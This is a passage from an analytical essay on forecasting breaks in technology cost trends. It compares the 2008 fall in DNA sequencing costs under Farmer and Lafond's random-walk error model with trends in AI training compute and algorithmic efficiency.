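| Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | 16.0 | 12.0 years | 15.8 years |

No quarterly drop in sequencing cost comes near ten years of progress at the earlier rate, even per megabase, where the change in coverage does not reduce the drop. By AI Impacts' definition, the best-known break in any cost curve of recent decades would therefore probably not count as a discontinuity. But if NHGRI had published a figure only every four years, the same costs would show a moderate discontinuity of 12 years. With annual figures, the largest drop in cost per megabase would be just under the ten-year threshold.

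Part of the reason is that jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, which makes a large jump much harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. At the Sanger rate, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 70-fold in ten years, and a hundred years of progress would have brought it down to a few trillionths of a dollar. Message speed across the Atlantic had hardly changed for centuries before 1858, so one cable could equal two thousand years of earlier progress.

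The number of years of progress a drop represents also depends on the baseline rate. The threefold drop of 2015 equals 2.6 years of progress at the Sanger rate but about six and a half at the slow rate of the years just before it. Between July 2015 and November 2018 the cost did not fall at all, so against that baseline any drop would equal infinitely many years.

### Jumps and slopes

In AI Impacts' data, only 1.4% of new data points produced a large, robust discontinuity, and the average trend had about one per thousand years. Taken at face value, that rate implies a 2% chance of one in any 20-year forecast. But the average includes many ancient centuries with hardly any data, and most of the discontinuities came after 1800.

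Changes of slope are more common. Grace finds at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that the old rate no longer applies. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Although the book trend has no robust discontinuity, a forecast made from the old rate would have been too low by a factor of four after 150 years.

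Defenders of continuity can fairly reply that most of the ten events would not appear on a cost curve. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month. The survey's 16 "product features", such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. We would expect something like this from Christiano's argument about effort, since few people work on a feature for its own sake and many work on making things cheaper.

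They also point out that the 24% found in the sample of 50 technologies is the chance of a big jump at any point in a field's history. The chance of one in the years a forecast covers must be much smaller. People on Christiano's side added that the jump from nuclear weapons came from new physics, and doubted that AI had anything comparable ahead of it.

These replies are strong against the expectation of sudden jumps, but they do much less to protect a forecast from changes of slope. Sequencing costs never fell in one quarter by as much as five years of progress at the earlier rate, and laboratories had every reason to care about cost, yet the old trend was wrong by a factor of 168 four years after the switch. Forecasters can see costs falling faster and adjust, but they can't tell from the change how long the new slope will last. A forecaster who, in October 2011, extended the average rate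 up to that date would have put the cost in May 2022 about 1,300 times too low.

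## The view that breaks can be built into the margin of error

Farmer and Lafond base the margin of error for a cost forecast on how far earlier forecasts for many technologies missed, including those that ran into breaks. They do not try to predict when a cost curve will break or how long a new slope will last. For DNA sequencing, one test is whether a margin calculated in October 2007, after six fairly calm years of Sanger costs, would have been wide enough for the costs that followed.

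### Cost as a random walk

Their model works with y, the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year y changes by a fixed amount plus a random one:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The fixed part is the μ of Moore's law, or the *drift*. The random part, n(t), is that year's shock, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, the *volatility*. Solar modules have a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so their cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. In roughly two years out of three, the change is between a 5% rise and a 22% fall.

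Most earlier researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated each year's distance from the line as independent noise. The two models differ in what happens after a surprise. Suppose a technology costs $100 and has a drift of −0.10, and in the first year some accident makes it half as expensive again as expected. With a straight line, the accident has no effect on later years, and the expected cost after ten years is still $37. In a random walk the shocks add up,

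y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

so the first one never drops out of the sum, and the expected cost after ten years is $55.

Every shock in this model is therefore a small level shift. The model doesn't allow the slope to change, because μ is constant. If the rate of improvement changes for several years, the model can only represent that as a long run of shocks in the same direction, which independent shocks rarely produce.

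### How the error grows

The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average past change. If a forecaster uses the last m yearly changes, the estimated drift is

μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m

and the forecast for τ years ahead is y(t) + μ̂τ. Only the first and last costs affect the estimated drift, because the ones in between cancel out. They still matter for the margin of error, since the forecaster estimates K from how much the yearly changes differ from their average. Converting the forecast back into dollars gives the median of the possible costs.

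The forecast can miss for two reasons. The future brings τ new shocks, each with variance K², which together contribute τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. As an average of m changes, it has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that error by τ, which contributes τ²K²/m. The total variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

and its square root is the standard error of the forecast.

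With a volatility of 0.10 and five past changes, the standard error is 0.11 after one year, 0.32 after five and 1.0 after twenty. In dollars, that is a margin of about 12% after one year and a factor of 2.7 either way after twenty. Yearly shocks and the uncertain drift contribute equally to the error when the forecast covers as many years as the data. Beyond that, the drift matters more, so a longer record narrows the margin considerably. With 16 past changes instead of five, the twenty-year factor drops from 2.7 to 2.0.

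The formula treats K as known, but a forecaster has to estimate it from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t-distribution, which gives large misses a higher probability than the normal distribution does. With five past changes, this doubles the expected squared error.

Dividing each forecast miss by its estimated standard error puts all the technologies on the same scale. Missing the price of milk by 5% may be as surprising as missing the price of transistors by 50%. With the misses scaled this way, the forecaster can pool them and check whether misses of each size occur as often as the formula implies.

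### Six thousand hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology and every possible past date, they estimated the drift and volatility from the five most recent yearly changes, then forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

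The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They replace the independent shock with v(t) + θv(t−1), so that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. With θ = 0.63, the model matches the errors well at nearly all horizons, and the pooled errors follow the predicted distribution. Over long horizons, this makes the margin of error about 38% wider than it would be with independent shocks.

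That 38% includes the allowance for breaks. A change of slope that lasts a few years appears in the data as several surprises in the same direction, and θ reflects this pattern. Farmer and Lafond say that their data contain several clear structural breaks, but that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting impossible.

Two other results support their view. Their forecast errors shrank as they used more past changes, up to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's drift stays the same over time. If drifts changed often, old data would make forecasts worse, and short records would do better. They also simulated shocks with a higher chance of extreme values and found that these mainly increased the errors at short horizons, so occasional huge shocks are not the main reason the simple formula falls short. At horizons beyond 11 years, however, they found signs of bias, with costs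 falling a little more slowly than forecast.

The value of 0.63 is less secure than the rest, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors it is then used to explain. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which their tests reject as too low. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

### Which technologies were in the test

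Farmer and Lafond arrived at their 53 technologies after removing 13 series whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole recorded period, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. A forecaster partway through one of these series could not have known that it would later be removed. A technology that improves for ten years and then stops is more likely to be removed than one that keeps improving, so the sample probably leaves out some of the breaks that would cause the largest forecasting errors.

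The remaining series mostly cover industrial materials. The table labels 39 of the 53 as chemical, a category that includes metals such as aluminium, and much of the chemical data ends abruptly because it comes from a consulting firm's 1972 book. Long series also contribute far more forecasts than short ones. Milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or a fifth. Sequencing, with 13 years of data, accounts for 28, only 12 of which span the 2008 change of method.

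Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight does not change the results qualitatively, so milk is not distorting them. But the test shows only that the margin of error is right on average across 53 technologies, most of them improving by less than 12% a year. An investor with a stake in all of them could rely on that, but someone forecasting a single technology whose replacement is already on sale has less reason to, because that technology is no longer typical of the group.

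### The same method with Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues did the same with Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production instead of time. The yearly change in the logarithm of the cost becomes ω times the growth of cumulative production, plus a shock. The error variance again has one part for future shocks and one for uncertainty in the estimate of ω. If production grows at a constant rate, the formula is the same as before. Their forecasts used the actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

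They kept 51 of the 53 technologies. DNA sequencing was one of the two they dropped, because they had no production figures for it. Their conclusion that the errors fit the model therefore comes from data that exclude the largest break in the original collection. They also found that the best value for the autocorrelation depended on the length of the past record and the forecast horizon. They take this as a sign that the model is misspecified or that its parameters change over time. A learning rate that changed partway through a series would have this effect, but so would several other flaws.

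The NHGRI-funded centres did report their output, so a rough calculation for sequencing is possible. In the Sanger years, each doubling of cumulative output came with a cost cut of about 40%. Extending that rate over the 9.8 doublings between October 2007 and October 2011 gives a forecast of about $48,000 per genome. The actual figure was $7,743, so the forecast was about six times too high, though still far closer than extrapolating the trend over time. But nobody in 2007 could have known that output would grow so much. The learning rate also changed, and a forecaster in 2011 who assumed that costs would keep falling by 50% per doubling, as they had during the steep fall, would have been too optimistic.

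### Sequencing's place in the table

Farmer and Lafond's sequencing series runs from 2001 to 2013 and uses one inflation-adjusted NHGRI figure a year. Its drift of −0.84 and volatility of 0.83 are both the largest among the 53 improving technologies. The next largest drift is −0.58, for hard disks, and the next largest volatility is 0.38, for computer memory.

These two numbers and the 12 yearly changes behind them are enough to calculate a forecast. Five years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/12, or 7.08, so the standard error is 0.83 × √7.08, or 2.2. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the one-standard-error band runs from about one-ninth of the central forecast to nine times it. With autocorrelation of 0.63, that factor of nine becomes roughly eighteen.

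A genome cost $5,096 in October 2013. At the average drift, it would have cost about $76 five years later, with a one-standard-error band from $8 to about $700. The actual cost in November 2018 was $1,392, or a little under $1,300 in 2013 dollars. That is about 17 times the forecast but only 1.3 standard errors away, which is an ordinary miss by the method's own standard. Farmer and Lafond could fairly call the forecast a success, since the fast decline ended during the forecast period and the margin of error was wide enough to allow for that.

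The band is too wide to have been much use to anyone planning a study. Two standard errors either way gives a range from just under a dollar to more than $6,000, which includes an increase in the price of sequencing. The band is this wide only because the series already included the 2008 break.

### Forecasting across the breaks

A forecaster in October 2007 had no such series. In the yearly data from September 2002 to October 2007, the logarithm of the cost fell by an average of 0.43 a year, with a range of 0.28 to 0.77 and a volatility of 0.20. Those five changes give a forecast of $4.6 million for October 2008 and a 95% margin of $2.5 million to $8.6 million, allowing for the small sample. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* gives the actual figure as $342,502.

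The table compares four forecasts made from the same series, all calculated with Farmer and Lafond's formula and without autocorrelation.

| Forecast made | Data used | Target date | Forecast | Actual | Miss | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2007 | 2002–2007 | Oct 2008 | $4.6 million | $342,502 | 14 times too high | 12 |
| Oct 2007 | 2002–2007 | Oct 2011 | $1.3 million | $7,743 | about 170 times too high | 9 |
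| Oct 2011 | 2007–2011 | Apr 2015 | $20 | $4,211 | about 210 times too low | 2.2 |
| Oct 2011 | 2001–2011 | Apr 2015 | $290 | $4,211 | 15 times too low | 1.4 |

The second and third forecasts missed by similar factors, but only the second was far outside its margin. Yearly declines varied little in the Sanger years, so the estimated volatility was small and the margin narrow. By 2011 the yearly declines had ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 on the logarithmic scale, with a volatility of 0.93. Under the method, a miss by a factor of about 210 then had a one-in-nine chance.

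A long and varied record also gave a better central forecast. Using all ten yearly changes up to October 2011, which include the slow Sanger years as well as the fast ones, gives a forecast of $290, still badly wrong but much closer than $20. This supports Farmer and Lafond's advice to use as much past data as possible. People at the time were more inclined to extend the recent rate. Physics Today's *IPF 2010* (2010) put the fall in cost at about tenfold a year, with no sign of slowing. Starting from NHGRI's figure for October 2010, a tenfold fall each year would have brought the cost of a genome to $291 by October 2012, but it was $6,618. The cost had fallen only 2.4-fold in the year before the article appeared.

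The 2008 miss of 12 standard errors doesn't refute the model. The model uses a t-distribution, which allows for the small sample and gives a miss this large a probability of about one in 3,000. Under a normal distribution, it would be practically impossible. The 53 technologies supply 684 one-year forecasts, so there was roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would miss by as much. But a forecaster in 2007 could not have known it would be the sequencing forecast, and would hardly have changed plans over a risk of one in 3,000.

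The four years after the switch also show why the random walk handles a slope change poorly. Measured against the Sanger drift, the yearly shocks from 2008 to 2011 were −2.6, −1.2, −0.5 and −0.9. All four made sequencing cheaper, and the last three together contributed about as much to the total miss as the first. Even the smallest was more than twice the volatility estimated in 2007. Letting part of each shock carry over into the next year, with an autocorrelation of 0.63, would have reduced the four-year miss only from about nine standard errors to seven.

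### Borrowing volatility from other technologies

One possible remedy is to stop relying on the technology's own calm past and estimate its volatility from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. A straight line through their 53 points gives

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

and accounts for 87% of the variation. They know of no reason to have expected this in advance. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

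With the Sanger drift of −0.43, the formula gives a volatility of 0.35 instead of 0.20, and the miss in October 2008 shrinks from 12 standard errors to about seven. But sequencing, with its break, is the most extreme point on the chart and pulls the line upwards. Refitting the line to the other 52 technologies in the published table gives roughly K = 0.03 − 0.57μ. That lowers the Sanger volatility to 0.28 and raises the miss to more than eight standard errors. Even if the forecaster had used the volatility of computer memory, the highest of the other 52, the miss would have been about six standard errors.

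The remedy fails mainly because very few technologies improve as fast as sequencing. Only five of the 53 have a drift beyond −0.12: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and sequencing. The other four are too few to estimate reliably how often a fast-improving technology has a break like the one in 2008. The same shortage would affect any attempt to borrow a margin of error for algorithmic efficiency in AI, where a halving every eight months means a drift of about −1.04, beyond the end of the chart.

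A single volatility also describes rare, very large events poorly, because a band wide enough to include them is useless in ordinary years. For the 2008 miss to lie within two standard errors, the forecaster would have needed a volatility of 1.19. The band for each preceding year would then have extended about 14-fold in both directions, although the yearly change never differed from its average by more than a factor of 1.4.

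A forecaster could instead treat ordinary years and breaks separately, with a narrow band for most years and a small yearly chance of a break of uncertain size. This describes the history of sequencing better, but it requires estimates of how likely a break is and how large it would be. The historical surveys of jumps in section 5 could supply a rough starting value for the likelihood. Knowing what engineers are working on helps in estimating the size and in judging whether a break is more likely than usual in a particular year.

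### The $1,000 genome as a forecast

In February 2004 NHGRI, one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), published its own expectations in two NIH calls for research proposals. A genome cost between $10 million and $50 million at the time. In *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004), NIH asked for a hundredfold cut in the cost of a mammalian genome, to about $100,000, and said the technology might be ready for early commercial use within five years. In *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004), it asked for a ten-thousandfold cut, to about $1,000, and expected this to take as much as ten years. Jeff Schloss, who directed the programme, said he thought the science was ready, according to Genome Biology's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* (2004).

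These were goals, but they included dates and amounts, so we can score them as forecasts. For comparison, the table also extends the average rate from the start of NHGRI's series in September 2001 to January 2004.

| Date | Extended trend | 2004 goal | NHGRI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | $2.2 million | $100,000 | $232,735 |
| January 2014 | $170,000 | $1,000 | $4,008 |

The goals were too optimistic by factors of about two and four, while the trend was too pessimistic by factors of about ten and 42. The first goal was only months late. According to an NHGRI release of September 2010, reprinted by Technology Networks, the programme surpassed it during 2009. The second took until 2019, but a ten-thousandfold cut from a starting cost of between $10 million and $50 million gives a cost of $1,000 to $5,000, and the January 2014 figure lies within that range.

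Farmer and Lafond's method could not have been used in 2004, because NHGRI's series was less than three years old and did not have five yearly changes until October 2006. Even then, the data would have given little reason to forecast anything but steady decline. But most researchers trying to make sequencing cheaper expected the capillary machines to reach a lower limit of perhaps $5 million per genome after a few more halvings, and the cost figures did not show that limit. At the Sanger rate, costs would have reached it in about August 2008. Anyone who knew this could have concluded that the trend would soon either flatten or continue on different machines.

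By 2007 people also knew that the different machines were coming. That August, NHGRI's press release *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster* announced that several technologies with great potential to reach the $100,000 goal had recently gone on sale or would do so within months. The margin of error calculated from the Sanger costs two months later would have been the same without that news.

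The goals deserve less credit than the table suggests. NIH defined both in terms of a sequence at least as good as the mouse genome of 2002, which researchers had assembled from scratch. The calls did accept cheaper re-sequencing as a shorter-term aim, and re-sequencing is what NHGRI's figures measure from 2008 onwards. By the main definition, costs missed the ten-year goal by much more than a factor of four. NIH also paid for work towards the goals it had set. In October 2004, NHGRI (2004) awarded more than $38 million in grants to 18 teams, including 454 Life Sciences, whose machine supplied the first post-Sanger figure in the series.

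The target date also moved. NIH's *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies The $1000 Genome* (2006), which renewed the call that September, still put the $1,000 goal about ten years away, and the next version put it five to ten years away. Counting ten years from 2006 makes the forecast look better, because NHGRI's figure for November 2016 was $1,356. A goal whose date moves with each renewal of the programme is hard to score fairly, and counting from 2004 is the stricter test.

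NIH was also wrong about which method would succeed. It expected machines that add bases step by step to many fragments on a surface to cut the cost a hundredfold, and thought a ten-thousandfold cut would probably need something like nanopores, which read a single strand as it passes through a tiny hole. But in January 2014 NHGRI's figures came from Illumina machines, which are of the first kind, and the cost had fallen about 7,200-fold in ten years. The engineers forecast the total improvement quite well but misjudged how much each method would contribute. This is some evidence that a forecast can survive a change of method, though the people who made this one were planning the change.

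Experts don't always do this well. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, and they recommend using expert forecasts alongside their own method. In 2007 the two methods would have disagreed sharply about sequencing. The Sanger trend pointed to a cost of about $3.0 million for October 2009, with a two-standard-error range from $1.5 million to $5.9 million, while the funders expected about $100,000 around then. Widening the trend's margin a little would not have reconciled the two forecasts. A forecaster would have done better to ask whether the new machines worked. The actual cost in October 2009 was $70,333.

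## AI training compute and algorithmic efficiency across changes of method

Forecasts of AI often start from training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency, the performance developers get from a given amount of computing. Both have been doubling in less than a year and have kept growing through several changes of method. This seems to support the view that trends survive such changes, but neither measure is a price, so neither compares directly with the price of a genome.

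### Spending and the price of an operation

The number of operations in a training run equals the money spent on computing multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. Training compute therefore corresponds to the sequencing centres' output in megabases, and only the price of an operation corresponds to their cost per megabase.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. These rates imply that a dollar buys about 1.43 times as many operations each year as the year before, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 1.49 from chip sales. On a logarithmic scale, rising spending accounts for about 78% of the growth in training compute. In sequencing it accounted for none of the growth between 2007 and 2011, when the centres' output rose sharply while their budget shrank slightly. If AI developers stopped raising their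 budgets, training compute would double about every 21 months at the chip-sales rate, instead of every five.

The price of a computing operation has changed much like the sequencing curve after 2011. Epoch AI divides the performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's previous flagship, the H100, rose only 25% in almost three years, partly through price cuts. At the end of 2024, the first Blackwell chip had almost twice the H100's performance per dollar.

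Over a longer period the steps average out. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also a gain of 49% a year. The cost of an operation therefore falls by about a third every year, close to the 35% annual fall in sequencing costs during the Sanger years. Like NHGRI's figures, these prices for Nvidia's chips include the supplier's margin. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look cheaper than Nvidia's.

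### The bend around 2010

Training compute began to grow faster when the method changed to deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, usually on graphics chips. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made deep learning famous in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards. Epoch AI estimates from 428 notable models since 2010 that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year, doubling every 5.4 months.

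Sequencing costs happened to change at rates similar to those for training compute, halving about every 20 months before their bend and about every five months after it. Extending the old trend in training compute from 2010 would have produced a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 90 after four years, an error similar in size to the factor of 168 for sequencing.

The causes differ, however. The new sequencing machines greatly lowered the cost of a product that laboratories already wanted. Deep learning gave developers a reason to buy more computing, because larger training runs kept producing better results. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to spending. Spending can grow that quickly for a long time when budgets start at the price of two graphics cards, but not once budgets are large relative to the economy.

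The growth was also uneven. According to Epoch AI, the largest runs grew quickly in the early years of deep learning and more slowly once they passed about 10²² operations. It tentatively suggests that growth slowed because developers could no longer rely on small clusters of graphics chips and had to build large dedicated ones. Its fit leaves out two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their computing to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, so two unusual models can shift a bend in the trend.

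### What the 2025 and 2026 data show

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ in 2023. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, the most of any model in Epoch AI's records. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. This might be a slight slowdown, but the figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's interval for annual growth since 2020 is fourfold to sixfold.

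Evidence for 2026 is thinner. In May, Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it had little data on closed models after early 2025. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028. These estimates imply growth of a little under fourfold a year, but they rest on guesses about which models were that large.

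Developers' spending on computing is still growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals also cover research and the cost of running models for customers, so they are a poor guide to the size of any single training run.

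The arrival of reasoning models may have weakened the link between spending and the size of pretraining runs. Each major GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern, but OpenAI broke with it in 2025. GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model, had disappointed a few months earlier, and reinforcement learning offered a cheaper way to improve models. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the step to early reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost more to run. A change of method can evidently slow the growth of an input by giving developers a better use for their money.

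### Limits that need no change of method

Epoch AI also splits the growth of training compute since 2018 into three physical causes. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and bought chips that were 1.41 times as fast. Each of these can reach a limit while the method stays the same.

The limit on training time is the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that there are economic reasons not to let one run for more than about nine months. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. After four years, training compute would be about a quarter of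 what the earlier trend would have produced. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would then reach the other limits sooner.

Money and chip supply are hard to separate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If their share is 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Continuing to grow fourfold would require the world's investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, and that investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

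Chip factories set a similar limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips took up about 15% of the relevant factory capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before growth depends on new factories. It projected that compute scaling would slow by perhaps 2029. Other parts of the supply chain may be the tightest constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025.

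Electricity supply delays growth in AI computing capacity more than it caps it. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use, and a site that size takes about two years to build. OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. Because developers must commit to sites years ahead, construction plans give forecasters some warning of a slowdown, as the new sequencing machines did of a speed-up.

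Growth in the supply of AI computing power has already slowed once without a new method. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, as buyers rushed in after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Model designs didn't change much in between. A forecast based only on 2023 sales would have overestimated later growth.

The limits on budgets and factories are not yet clearly visible in the fivefold trend, just as the $5 million floor for capillary sequencing was not visible in its cost trend. We will learn more about the fivefold trend's future by calculating the spending it implies for 2030 than by measuring its past slope more precisely.

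### What algorithmic efficiency measures

Algorithmic efficiency compares two ways of training a model. Suppose an old method A needs C operations to reach some level of performance, and a new method B needs fewer. The gain f is defined so that

B with C / f(C) operations performs as well as A with C operations.

If A needs 10²² operations and B needs 10²⁰, the gain is 100. The gain is written f(C) because it may differ between small and large runs. "Method" here means everything except the number of operations: the design of the network, the training settings and, in most estimates, the choice and cleaning of the training text.

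*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives the cleanest early estimate. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Like NHGRI's cost curve, this estimate tracks a product that stays the same throughout.

Language models offer no such fixed product, since any benchmark that early models could attempt became too easy for later ones. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to data on hundreds of models. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight months. But their formula assumes that algorithmic progress follows a constant exponential trend, so the data could change the trend's slope but could not show sudden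 jumps. The steady eight-month halving is therefore partly an assumption, and it can't count as evidence that changes of method leave the trend intact.

Ho later reviewed his own estimate and others in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Estimates in the literature range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's formula assumed that all laboratories use equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make estimated progress up to nine times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating, but his best guess is still about tenfold a year when training after pretraining is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

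Simply comparing models that perform equally well can mislead, as similar comparisons can in sequencing. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating this difference between two companies as a trend would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

### How few changes account for the gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same pretraining loss. Most changes saved less than half the computing. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them gave a predicted gain of 21.7-fold over an older type of network, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

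That older type was the LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all language models, directly compares the words of a passage with one another. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage was larger for better models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

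The growing gap follows from the way loss falls as computing rises. For each type of network, the loss above an irreducible minimum shrinks roughly as a power of the number of operations:

LSTM: a · C^(−α)  transformer: b · C^(−β), with β larger than α

Setting the two equal and solving for the transformer's computing gives a gain of

f(C) = k · C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If β were twice α, the gain would grow as the square root of C, so a training run with 100 times as many operations would get ten times as much benefit from the same switch. These exponents are invented, but any difference in the same direction makes the gain grow with scale.

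A change in how developers divided computing between model size and training text also mattered more at scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with growing computing budgets to put most of the increase into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice wasted little computing at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested and much more at the larger sizes used later.

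Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and attribute a 352-fold efficiency gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on the amount of training compute, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress looks more like a series of jumps than a smooth trend.

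Developers switched to transformers only once, but they kept training larger models, and each increase in size raised the measured gain from the switch. On a chart, this single change of method combined with steadily rising compute would therefore produce a nearly smooth curve. The benefits of parallel sequencing also arrived over several years.

It also means that algorithmic efficiency and training compute are not separate trends. If limits on money or chips slowed the growth of training runs, much of the measured efficiency gain would slow too, even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has favoured large scale, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available compute.

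The main weakness is the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs used about 10¹⁸ operations, and their LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷, but the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10²² operations. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic. A small error in an exponent becomes large over five orders of magnitude, and since few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, better settings might have narrowed the gap. The experiments make it credible that a few changes account for most of the progress, but 88% is much more precise than the evidence allows.

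The choice of baseline can also create or remove a trend. Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, successive models of this kind improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they stay twice as efficient from year to year. Both results are correct, but only the second is a guide to what developers already using transformers can expect.

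### Better methods or better text

Some of the gain may come from better training text rather than better algorithms. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it does. Developers used to train on almost raw web pages, and now they filter the text heavily, rewrite it and generate more with other models. But Millidge sees signs that changes to the networks and training methods have begun to contribute more again.

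Training on generated text makes it harder to count the compute behind a model. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting only the small model's training gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but the small model could not exist without the large one. NHGRI's curve similarly left out the cost of developing new machines, though that omission was probably small.

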